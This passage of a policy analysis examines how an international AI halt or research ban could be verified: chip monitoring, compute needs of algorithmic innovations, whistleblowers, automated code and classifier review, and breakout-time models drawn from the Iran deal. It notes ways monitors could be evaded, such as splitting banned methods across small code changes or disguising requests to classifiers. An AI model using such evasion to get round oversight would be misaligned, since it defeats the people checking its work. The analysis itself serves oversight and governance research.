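| Workloads | Only where chips may run | Yes | Fairly well, if reruns can happen in a place both sides trust |
| Research code | For any training the ban allows | For confirming where the model came from | Poorly once a foreign inspector has read it |
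| Model parameters | For some permitted models | Yes | Well, if a sealed computer works |
| Test questions | Rarely | Yes | Fairly well, and testers can write new ones |
| Test result | Rarely | Yes | Well, if it is only pass or fail |

Chip locations are sensitive because a rival could use them to plan an attack or sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues add that inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its security systems, its hardware and that hardware's vulnerabilities. But a rival can probably already see the large sites by satellite, much as spies could count warships between the wars, so enforcing a limit on very large training runs reveals little new. A lower limit is more intrusive because inspectors have to visit small sites that a rival would not otherwise have found, including some that belong to armies and intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI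 infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

Research code and elicitation methods are harder to protect than chip locations, because inspectors can't forget them once they have seen them. If sealed tests worked, verifying a halt might expose less of a developer's research than the code checks in MIRI's draft would. For now, sealed tests don't work well enough to certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so states would give up fewer secrets under a ban enforced mostly by counting chips and switching them off.

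Supporters of a halt could reduce the difference by choosing a trigger that is less sensitive to test. AI research tasks, such as improving a training program, would not help a terrorist, and testers could write many of them from published work. Inspectors could read these tasks and might also read a model's answers, provided the tasks stayed well away from the developer's own methods. Such a test would be fairly open, but it could miss a model that was much better at its developer's secret research than at ordinary AI research.

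## Checking a prohibition on algorithmic research

AI could still improve if every state kept its training runs below the limit, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. MIRI's draft agreement therefore prohibits some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they don't see how a ban could last without it.

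Each year, steady gains in efficiency reduce the size of the cluster that inspectors need to find, and progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years' progress in one step. Inspectors can anticipate steady gains, but they might get no warning of a jump. Someone could also succeed with an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips, and then chip limits would do little.

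The draft covers methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training over unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It includes chips because more efficient ones use less power for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Officials would ban some of this research and let the rest continue under monitoring. Parties could not fund, teach, publish or host the banned part, so a state would be responsible if one of its companies paid a researcher in a second country to use chips in a third. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

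Ideas are harder to inspect than chips because they leave little physical trace. Baker and colleagues compare each input to AI in this way. Chips are specialised and fill large buildings, but a new training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can remember. Inspectors can also find missing chips by subtracting the ones they have located from a factory's output, but they have no such total for ideas. They have to look for evidence connected to an idea, such as the people who had it, the experiments that tested it and the models trained with it.

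They would also have to agree on what counts as prohibited research, and MIRI admits that it has no good working definition yet. Work like FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of a language model's standard calculations, is hard to classify. An engineer could develop something similar to serve customers more cheaply, but it would also make training cheaper.

### How many chips research needs

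If algorithmic research required large clusters, inspectors who monitored chips would catch most of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks whether large clusters were needed for 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, it estimates the computation used in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

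About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with 8 H100s or fewer. Nine took almost no computation because they were faster ways of getting the same mathematical result, so they needed no long training run to confirm them. MIRI interprets the same data to mean that about two-thirds would have been possible with 16 H100s, the cluster size that its draft does not restrict.

The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to repeat some of the experiments, at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

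| Innovation | Computation in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.4 hours |
| RMSNorm, a way of keeping training stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.8 hours |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 22 hours |
| ZeRO, a way of splitting a large model across chips | Negligible | Not possible at the original scale, which took the equivalent of 50 H100s |

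These figures understate the computing resources the inventors used. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and most later work to confirm that an idea still worked in larger models. He also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP.

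*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each algorithmic innovation helps at different scales. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations, and used estimates from other studies for those they couldn't test. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

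Much of the difference seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the run. An LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that even an early kind of Transformer would have about a 350-fold advantage. Epoch AI also reports that some innovations brought little benefit at small scale, or even made models worse. A researcher with a few chips might therefore invent something important without realising it.

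This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better-tuned settings could change the gap.

Both findings can be true, because Barnett measured what it took to produce a first result, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the result helped in a large run. Together they suggest that a ban on large runs would slow research without stopping it. The slowdown could be temporary, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why so many innovations favour large scale: developers were buying more chips every year and had no reason to look for other kinds. Barnett similarly expects that researchers short of chips would turn to methods that suit small clusters.

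DeepSeek is the usual example of progress under restrictions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy export rules. Meta needed 31 million for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is right, DeepSeek was far less restricted than a laboratory would be under MIRI's draft, since sixteen of the same chips would have needed about 20 years for that run.

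Hidden clusters weaken the protection further. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at 350 times at a scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in 19 days. An undeclared site with 10,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could do it in about three-quarters of an hour.

### Three kinds of violator and 28 mechanisms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how inspectors might check a research ban. Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with tight security and its own hidden data centres. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, known to inspectors and generally law-abiding, might continue some prohibited work. Academics or small groups might carry on out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new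 approach.

He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance registration of research plans, signed statements from staff |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
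| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for models, algorithms and data |

Scher notes that five of them, including all three in the last group, aren't verification in the usual sense, because they prevent violations or encourage compliance instead of collecting evidence.

He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective against secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of code and of what models are doing. He also gives high priority to reviewing declared training runs, because this could stop a secret project from using large monitored clusters to scale up its discoveries. These are informal judgements of costs and benefits, since no one has tried the mechanisms on a research ban.

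### Finding secret projects

Scher and Thiergart estimate that two measures against secret projects, whistleblower programmes and interviews, would take less than a year to set up.

Scher and colleagues model their payments to whistleblowers on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30% of the money it collects in sanctions. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It can fund these rewards from the companies it punishes, but a government running a secret AI project would not fine itself, so other states would have to pay. Scher and colleagues warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Their draft also offers informants and their families asylum, and cancels any contract that would keep them silent.

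Baker and colleagues suggest that staff meet inspectors regularly in person, so that an employer couldn't easily cut off contact. Staff could also privately read what their employer had declared about the work they do and report anything false. To discourage invented accusations, the programme would pay only for reports that someone else could confirm.

The chance of a leak depends on the size of the project. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 287 people, the number of contributors OpenAI credited for GPT-4, would have a 94% chance of exposure within a year. A project with 20 people would have an 18% chance. A careful government would also choose those 20 for their loyalty, and inspectors can't arrange meetings with staff they don't know exist.

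Intelligence agencies could look for those people through payments, chip rentals and unusual hiring. Scher expects this to be harder than finding a secret weapons programme, because AI work leaves little physical evidence beyond chips and data centres, and research needs few chips. If a ban stopped every laboratory from publishing AI research, agencies would also lose a traditional clue to secret work, a sudden stop in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

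Researchers keep notes, code and experimental results, so a search can produce strong evidence once someone knows where to look. Scher suggests that a judge accepted by the host country could approve international search warrants, which might stop a government from tipping off its own project. But the host would have to let the searchers in, and a state running the project would have a strong reason to delay them.

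### Checking laboratories that inspectors know about

Declared organisations are easier to check because inspectors can go inside. MIRI imagines that OpenAI would become a company that builds products on existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors working there full-time. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

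A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can compare equipment with written procedures, but an AI auditor would have to decide whether unfamiliar work was restricted research. Some auditors would answer to a rival government and might take what they learned home to a secret project. A handful of auditors also couldn't read everything a large company's engineers write.

Scher would therefore have an AI system screen all code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. It would send human inspectors only a short finding, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs and security flaws. The screening system would have to resist tricks by the people it checks, and inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code. It would also need to understand AI research well, but the agreement is meant to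 prevent AI systems that can do such research.

False alarms could burden inspectors. If a company's engineers made 10,000 code changes a day and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate ten innocent changes every day at that company alone. If they made the system flag fewer changes to save time, a careful violator could more easily hide a banned method by splitting it across small changes.

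### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors can look for the products of secret research as well as the research itself. MIRI's draft would restrict runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list. The list would initially include all the major known methods, so finding an unfamiliar one in use would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

This check can catch a secret project that invents a method on a small cluster and then needs a large one to use it. Such a project couldn't openly run the method above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips, and below that level it might not find out whether the method was useful. A project with its own large data centre wouldn't need the monitored chips. Improvements in training data would be harder to spot than new code. Scher suggests limits on AI-written text, but inspectors would need better methods to prove which data a developer had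 used.

Running a model can also be research, if a user asks it to design an algorithm or write code for an experiment. Scher proposes using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check users' requests, the model's answers and the tools it uses. AI companies already use classifiers to detect, for example, people seeking help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to make classifiers detect AI research too, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that they covered every conversation. Users could also disguise a request, or divide it into parts that look like ordinary programming.

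An operator could instead set its chips to run only approved models that can't do restricted research, though a model's failure on tests wouldn't prove that it can't. The closest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which Scher says has a poor record.

### How many people could do the research

Inspectors would have a much easier job if only a small group of people could advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. A member of the MIRI team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. At that rate, a threefold gain in efficiency that now takes one year would take three.

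The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a useful precedent for such a small group of researchers. It kept nuclear scientists from the former Soviet Union in peaceful jobs so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills elsewhere. States could likewise offer AI researchers permitted work, and could interview them or check where they are employed.

Most people would probably obey a legal ban, and investors would withdraw their money. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its level before the agreement. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

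Even if he is right, the remaining effort could be dangerous. One to ten per cent of 5,000 people is 50 to 500, and MIRI's researchers think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. The remaining effort might achieve little if it were scattered among academics, but the same number of skilled people would be a far greater threat if a government gathered them in one secret laboratory. The legal penalties wouldn't deter staff whose own government had ordered the work.

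A reader of MIRI's post suggested that a drug cartel could hire researchers and buy chips that the ban had made useless. The reply was that chips would keep their value because people could still run existing models on them, that governments would crack down on smuggling, and that few people have the necessary skills. This seems a good answer for a project that needs a frontier data centre, but it would be weaker once better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

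### When AI systems do the research

All the measures that rely on people work less well if AI systems can replace those people. In June 2026, Scher wrote that humans were still important to AI research but that this would probably change substantially within several years. A secret project that now needs both experts and chips may then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

Suppose a server with eight H100s could run 50 copies of a model that does research as well as a human expert. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then run 6,250 copies, more than the combined technical staff of the leading AI companies. This ignores the chips the copies would need for experiments, which might limit them more than a shortage of ideas would, though researchers disagree about how severe that limit is. The site would still draw only about 1 MW, and verifiers could not get information by bribing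 the copies, interviewing them or offering them asylum, as they could with human researchers.

Baker and colleagues point out that a project would still need people to lead it and to build and maintain its data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse and report prohibited work. A government could remove this training, but the people it needed to do so might report it.

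Automating research would also help inspectors. Monitoring every action of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person, and automated reviewers should improve along with the systems they check. These advantages apply only to declared chips, because inspectors would not be monitoring AI systems that do research on a hidden cluster.

Scher would therefore first try to prevent anyone from creating a model that can automate AI research. He gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and capping the model's score on tests of research ability. This would be a severe restriction, since programming is among the most useful things that current models do. If a model that can automate AI research already exists, its developers have to keep its parameters from being stolen, and Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced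 state.

### Surveillance, repression and harm to science

The mechanisms Scher lists include software that records what researchers do on their work devices, and secure workplaces where they can't bring their own phones. He warns that governments could use them for political repression, for suppressing legitimate research, or for spying on people well beyond what the agreement requires. A government that already persecutes its scientists could use a treaty as an excuse to persecute them more.

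Lie detectors could put many honest researchers under suspicion. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, screening 5,000 honest researchers would flag about 500 of them. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs had not been scientifically shown to be reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal might be useful as a reason to investigate further, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse.

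Legitimate science could suffer because no one can reliably predict what research will lead to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model, came partly from safety researchers and helped turn language models into useful chatbots. An official who reviewed the first proposals might have classed them as safety work or as capabilities research. The MIRI draft would also allow restrictions to extend to other approaches, including research on mapping the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

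Supporters of restrictions point to earlier controls. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that classed encryption as a weapon until 1996. That precedent is less encouraging, because strong encryption spread abroad anyway and the government eventually relaxed the rules.

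Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to build AI carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because the first superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the monitoring. The safeguards would also depend on domestic courts and institutions that some parties lack.

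Supporters of a research ban can also make an argument that assumes less about who would control superintelligence. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models, and a government that wanted to prevent this would have to monitor everyone who owned a computer. Supporters can argue that monitoring several thousand specialists now is less intrusive. They still have to show that the ban would work, because if it failed, the government could end up monitoring both the specialists and everyone who owns a computer.

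### Research before and after a trigger

A capability-triggered halt also postpones these burdens. Until the halt begins, researchers can publish and change jobs freely, and nobody has to decide which ideas are illegal.

A capability-triggered halt has to cover algorithmic research as well, or developers could use the pause in large training runs to make the next one much more efficient. The halt would start later than a ban might have, and the inspectors' list of approved methods would include everything discovered in the meantime. A small hidden cluster could therefore do more with legal methods than it could have under the earlier ban.

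The choice of trigger also affects how inspectors could check the ban. If the halt begins when a model can automate AI research, there would be few potential whistleblowers from the first day, and inspectors would depend on finding every significant cluster and monitoring what models do on it. If the trigger is help with biological weapons, the halt might begin while people still lead most research and could report violations. Negotiators who want to be able to rely on whistleblowers would have to add a separate trigger for research ability that takes effect before models can automate the work.

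Parties to a halt could prepare in the meantime by opening secure channels for whistleblowers, testing automated code review at willing companies and improving the security of models, without prohibiting any research. They would also have years of test results, which would help them notice an unexplained jump in performance after the halt began. A MIRI researcher considers letting international authorities run a supervised "shadow" project to find out what a secret project could achieve under a ban, but has mixed feelings because the authorities would be advancing the research they were trying to stop.

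The advantage of a ban depends on signing it before AI systems can do most of the research. Scher expects that AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement enters into force. In that case, a ban would lose much of its advantage, and hidden chips would be the main concern under both agreements.

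## How much time a cheating state would gain

The threat a hidden cluster or secret research team poses to an agreement depends on its breakout time, the time it needs to reach a decisive result. The term comes from nuclear negotiations, where it was central to the 2015 deal with Iran.

### The one-year aim of the Iran deal

A country's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need, in an all-out effort, to produce the weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how much uranium the country already has, how enriched that uranium is, and which centrifuges it can use. Ernest Moniz, the former US energy secretary who helped negotiate the Iran nuclear deal, says Iran's breakout time was a couple of months before the talks and one year or more under the deal. Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, to stockpile no more than 202 kilograms of it, and to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges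 of an old type. Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* estimates that these limits kept the breakout time at about 12 months for the deal's first decade. Inspectors would have seen the early signs of a breakout, so other governments would have had most of that year to respond.

Breakout time depends heavily on how enriched the starting stock of uranium is. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach the 90% that a bomb needs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Under an interim agreement, Iran diluted or converted its 20% stock, which lengthened its breakout time before the 2015 deal cut the number of centrifuges.

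Breakout time can also shrink while a country complies. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that Iran's breakout time would fall from a year to about 10 weeks starting in the deal's thirteenth year, even if Iran complied fully. The deal didn't last that long, as the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began breaching the limits in 2019. By 2024, NDTV put Iran's breakout time at weeks or days.

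Critics consider breakout time a rough measure. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that it covers producing the material for a bomb but not building one. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* adds that the measure assumes a government reckless enough to risk a military strike. For both reasons, Iran's rivals had more time than the number implied. With AI there may be no such extra time, since a developer can use a finished model the day training ends.

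### What a cheat in AI would race for

To calculate a breakout time for AI, analysts need to know what result counts as decisive, where the cheating state starts from, and how fast it can advance.

There is no agreed endpoint for estimating how long a cheating state would need. It could be a model that automates AI research, a model better than the rival's best, or superintelligence, and these may be months or years apart. The state would start from its best existing model and the methods its researchers know. Its speed would depend mostly on its chips, as the speed of uranium enrichment depends mostly on centrifuges.

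A final training run alone would take very little time. A state with a million H100s at 50% utilisation does 5 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) = 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days.

Breakout time in AI depends mainly on how much research is left to do. If a state knew exactly how to train the decisive model and had the chips ready, it could finish training it before other governments had settled a dispute over a single inspection. A real breakout would take longer because the developer would first have to do the research, running many experiments and training several intermediate models.

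Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ban may leave too little time to respond to a breakout, because it lets countries keep their chips. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They let countries keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce it to compensate for the shorter breakout time. They don't calculate how long a breakout would take under their draft.

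### How long a follower needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how much time a cheating state would gain. It models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it, that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes development while the leader remains paused.

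The follower closes the gap in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader by training on the answers of the leader's models or by copying published or stolen methods. Gan calls this second channel diffusion, and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap, a the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, and d the share that diffusion closes each month, the gap shrinks by a + dG a month. Solving for the moment when it reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

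T* = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a).

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13% of what remains. At first the follower gains 16.4 units a month, and at that rate it would draw level in six months. But diffusion weakens as there is less left to copy. After six months the gap is still about 32 units, and the follower needs another six to close it:

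T* = (1/0.13) × ln(1 + 13/3.4) ≈ 12 months.

This explains why published estimates of the American lead differ. Scher and colleagues expected the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates the raw lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up with a halted United States because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan adjusted his model to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgements taken from that page. In the fitted model, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, a figure that nobody has measured.

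For the leader to keep its lead, the other side of the inequality has to be smaller:

detection delay + response delay < T*.

In this case, the leader responds by restarting development. If it learns of the cheating after seven months and needs two more to get its researchers and chips back to work, it has used nine months of its twelve-month lead and is still ahead. If it learns after eleven months, the cheater will have caught up before the leader can restart.

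### Why the window shrinks

The gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but the time a cheating follower would need to close it shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins with the same AI model but more chips.

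| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The formula gives the same pattern. If the follower's own research speeds up from 3.4 units a month to 6.8 after a year and 13.6 after two, the catch-up time falls from about 12 months to 8.2 and then 5.2.

A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless even while everyone complies. Gan gives the example of inspectors who promise to detect cheating within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before that. He suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

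### When cheating pays

Gan also asks whether two governments would choose to keep the agreement, which depends on what cheating is worth to them. He assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country that is caught ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time, p, satisfies

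3.2 − p × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5, or p ≥ 32%.

Inspectors have to reach that 32% chance of detection within the catch-up time, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. At the start of the pause, monitoring must be intensive enough to uncover a secret programme in about 31 months on average. By month 24, it must be about twice as intensive. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from avoiding the race. At the cost Gan assumes, the two governments will pay for enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. It falls to that length in month 18.9, and after that each country would rather race than pay.

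| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

When monitoring is cheaper, the pause itself sets the limit, because a follower that started after month 31.8 couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Equal safety research helps because it makes complying safer, and so more valuable, without speeding up a cheater.

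The agreement holds here only in the sense that inspectors who catch 32% of cheats deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes. A government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2 in Gan's units, while each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating. A government that regards a successful breakout as a catastrophe would find this agreement inadequate from the first day, unless monitoring became much cheaper.

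### How much rests on the inputs

Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Some inputs are easier to check than others.

The estimate depends on how fast compute grows. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year, close to the 4.1-fold annual growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports in the compute used to train notable models. During a pause, however, the relevant figure is how many chips a country has, which seems to grow more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25-fold a year up to December 2027. At that rate, research capacity grows 1.5-fold a year, and in the example with 100 units the catch-up time after two years is 7.6 months instead of 5.2, so the window still closes, but later.

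The result also depends on how many chips the follower has. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is worth what 1.7% of the leader's compute would give. That looks low for China. By the ownership estimates of Koopmanschap and Barten and of Epoch AI, Chinese owners have about 8% as many chips as the five largest American owners, even without counting smuggled chips. In a similar case that Gan considers, the follower has about 7% of the leader's compute and copies correspondingly less. The follower's catch-up time then starts at 9.1 months, and the agreement holds only until month 8.0.

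Rivals with equal compute have even less time. A follower that is six months behind the leader and relies entirely on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could never start the agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

It's also debatable whether catching up would be decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But after restarting, the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If that milestone is what matters, the follower gained nothing by cheating. Gan's dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it for cyberattacks before its rival regained the lead.

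The threat to restart the race may not be credible either. In Gan's example, governments race again when they catch a cheat, because racing is better than waiting while the other side advances. The AI Futures Project's scenario, the source of his technical inputs, is much more dangerous. A race there carries about an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused even after discovering the cheating, and the threat would not deter the follower. Safety research makes a race more survivable as the pause goes on, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. In this scenario, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

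The problem is worse for MIRI's researchers, who expect a race to end in extinction. A government that shares their view can't deter cheating by threatening to race. It would have to stop the cheating state with sanctions, sabotage or force, and the response delay would include the time these measures take to work.

### A ban and a triggered halt on the same clock

Gan doesn't compare a blanket ban with a capability-triggered halt. The comparison that follows is an inference from his model, which may not support it.

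Gan's pause closely resembles a triggered halt. It begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers, which is a plausible trigger, and large clusters keep running for customers. At full speed, developers would need 18 months to go from that point to AI that surpasses all human experts. They would cover the first half of the distance in 15 months and the second in about three, because better models speed up the research. If testers set the trigger at the halfway point, a cheating state would need about three months to reach AI that surpasses all human experts.

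States that stop AI development under a capability-triggered halt are in a position like Iran's when it held uranium enriched to 20%, because most of the work is done and the remaining step is short. Iran could dilute its stock while inspectors watched, but a state that deletes a model can't prove that it kept no copy.

A ban stops further from the danger. To see how much that is worth, take a measure that Gan uses for two equal countries. If a decisive result lies Δ months of full-speed development beyond the frozen level, a state that starts cheating d months into the agreement needs

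12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months.

Suppose the dangerous level is four years of full-speed development away. The parties could sign a ban now, when Δ is 48, or continue for three years and stop when a test shows that they are 12 months short of that level. The table compares how long a cheating state would need to reach the dangerous level under each option on the same dates, assuming that it can use all of its country's chips.

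| Years from now | Triggered halt, chips keep growing | Ban, chips keep growing | Triggered halt, chip stock frozen at the trigger | Ban, chip stock frozen at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet in force | 48 months | Not yet in force | 48 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 11 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 5 | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 48 months |

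If chip production continues, the ban loses most of its advantage over the triggered halt. By the third year, a state cheating on the ban still has four years' worth of research to do, but it has 64 times as many chips as when the parties signed, so it finishes in 18 months. A state cheating on the triggered halt has only one year's worth left and finishes in 12 months. The ban gives inspectors six more months than the halt at that point, and only three more months two years later.

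The last two columns give cautious estimates, which assume that the cheating state can resume doubling its chips every six months on the day it breaks out. If it couldn't add any chips, it would need about 17 months under the halt and about 22 years under the ban, since four years of normal progress would have included a 256-fold increase in chips. The 22-year figure is consistent with the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect if governments dismantle the supply chain.

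MIRI's current draft is closer to the third column than the fifth because it allows factories to keep producing chips. To keep a ban's advantage over a long period, the parties would need to cap chips as well as training runs. They could check the cap with the same factory records they need for finding hidden chips.

A cap would be harder to add to a triggered halt than to a ban. If the parties waited for the trigger to impose one, the clusters would already be large, and if they imposed it earlier, they would accept much of a ban's economic cost before any test had shown danger. Capping production would also hurt ordinary customers.

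Other measures could delay a cheating state under either agreement. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Better security for models and methods may therefore delay a follower longer than export controls on chips, at least at the start of an agreement. This depends on the follower copying as much as Gan assumes, since security can do little to delay a rival that does its own research.

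### Unused chips and secret methods

Supporters of a later stop cite the growth of compute as an argument against a long ban. The AI Futures Project calls the chips that build up during an agreement "dry tinder", because developers could use all of them at once if the agreement collapsed.

In the table's scenarios, developers would reach the dangerous level in 48 months without an agreement. If a ban held for five years and then collapsed, and computing capacity kept growing throughout, they would reach it about seven months after the collapse, or 67 months from now. The ban would have delayed the danger by 19 months and given researchers five years to study weaker models. But the last four years' worth of progress would then take only seven months, leaving little time to notice and fix a misbehaving model. A triggered halt has the same weakness, and developers would need even less time to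 reach the dangerous level after it collapsed. Its supporters reply that researchers would at least have spent the pause studying models close to the dangerous ones.

How much this matters depends on how likely a collapse is. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the agreement, or be on course to, in the same period. These are guesses by people who prefer their own plan to an outright ban, but they suggest that inspectors' main problem might be a government that leaves openly. Plan A's fallback of destroying the chips depends on building each country's new data centres near its rival's territory. A cap on chip production would be a simpler way to limit the chips available after a collapse, though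 it would leave less compute for safety research.

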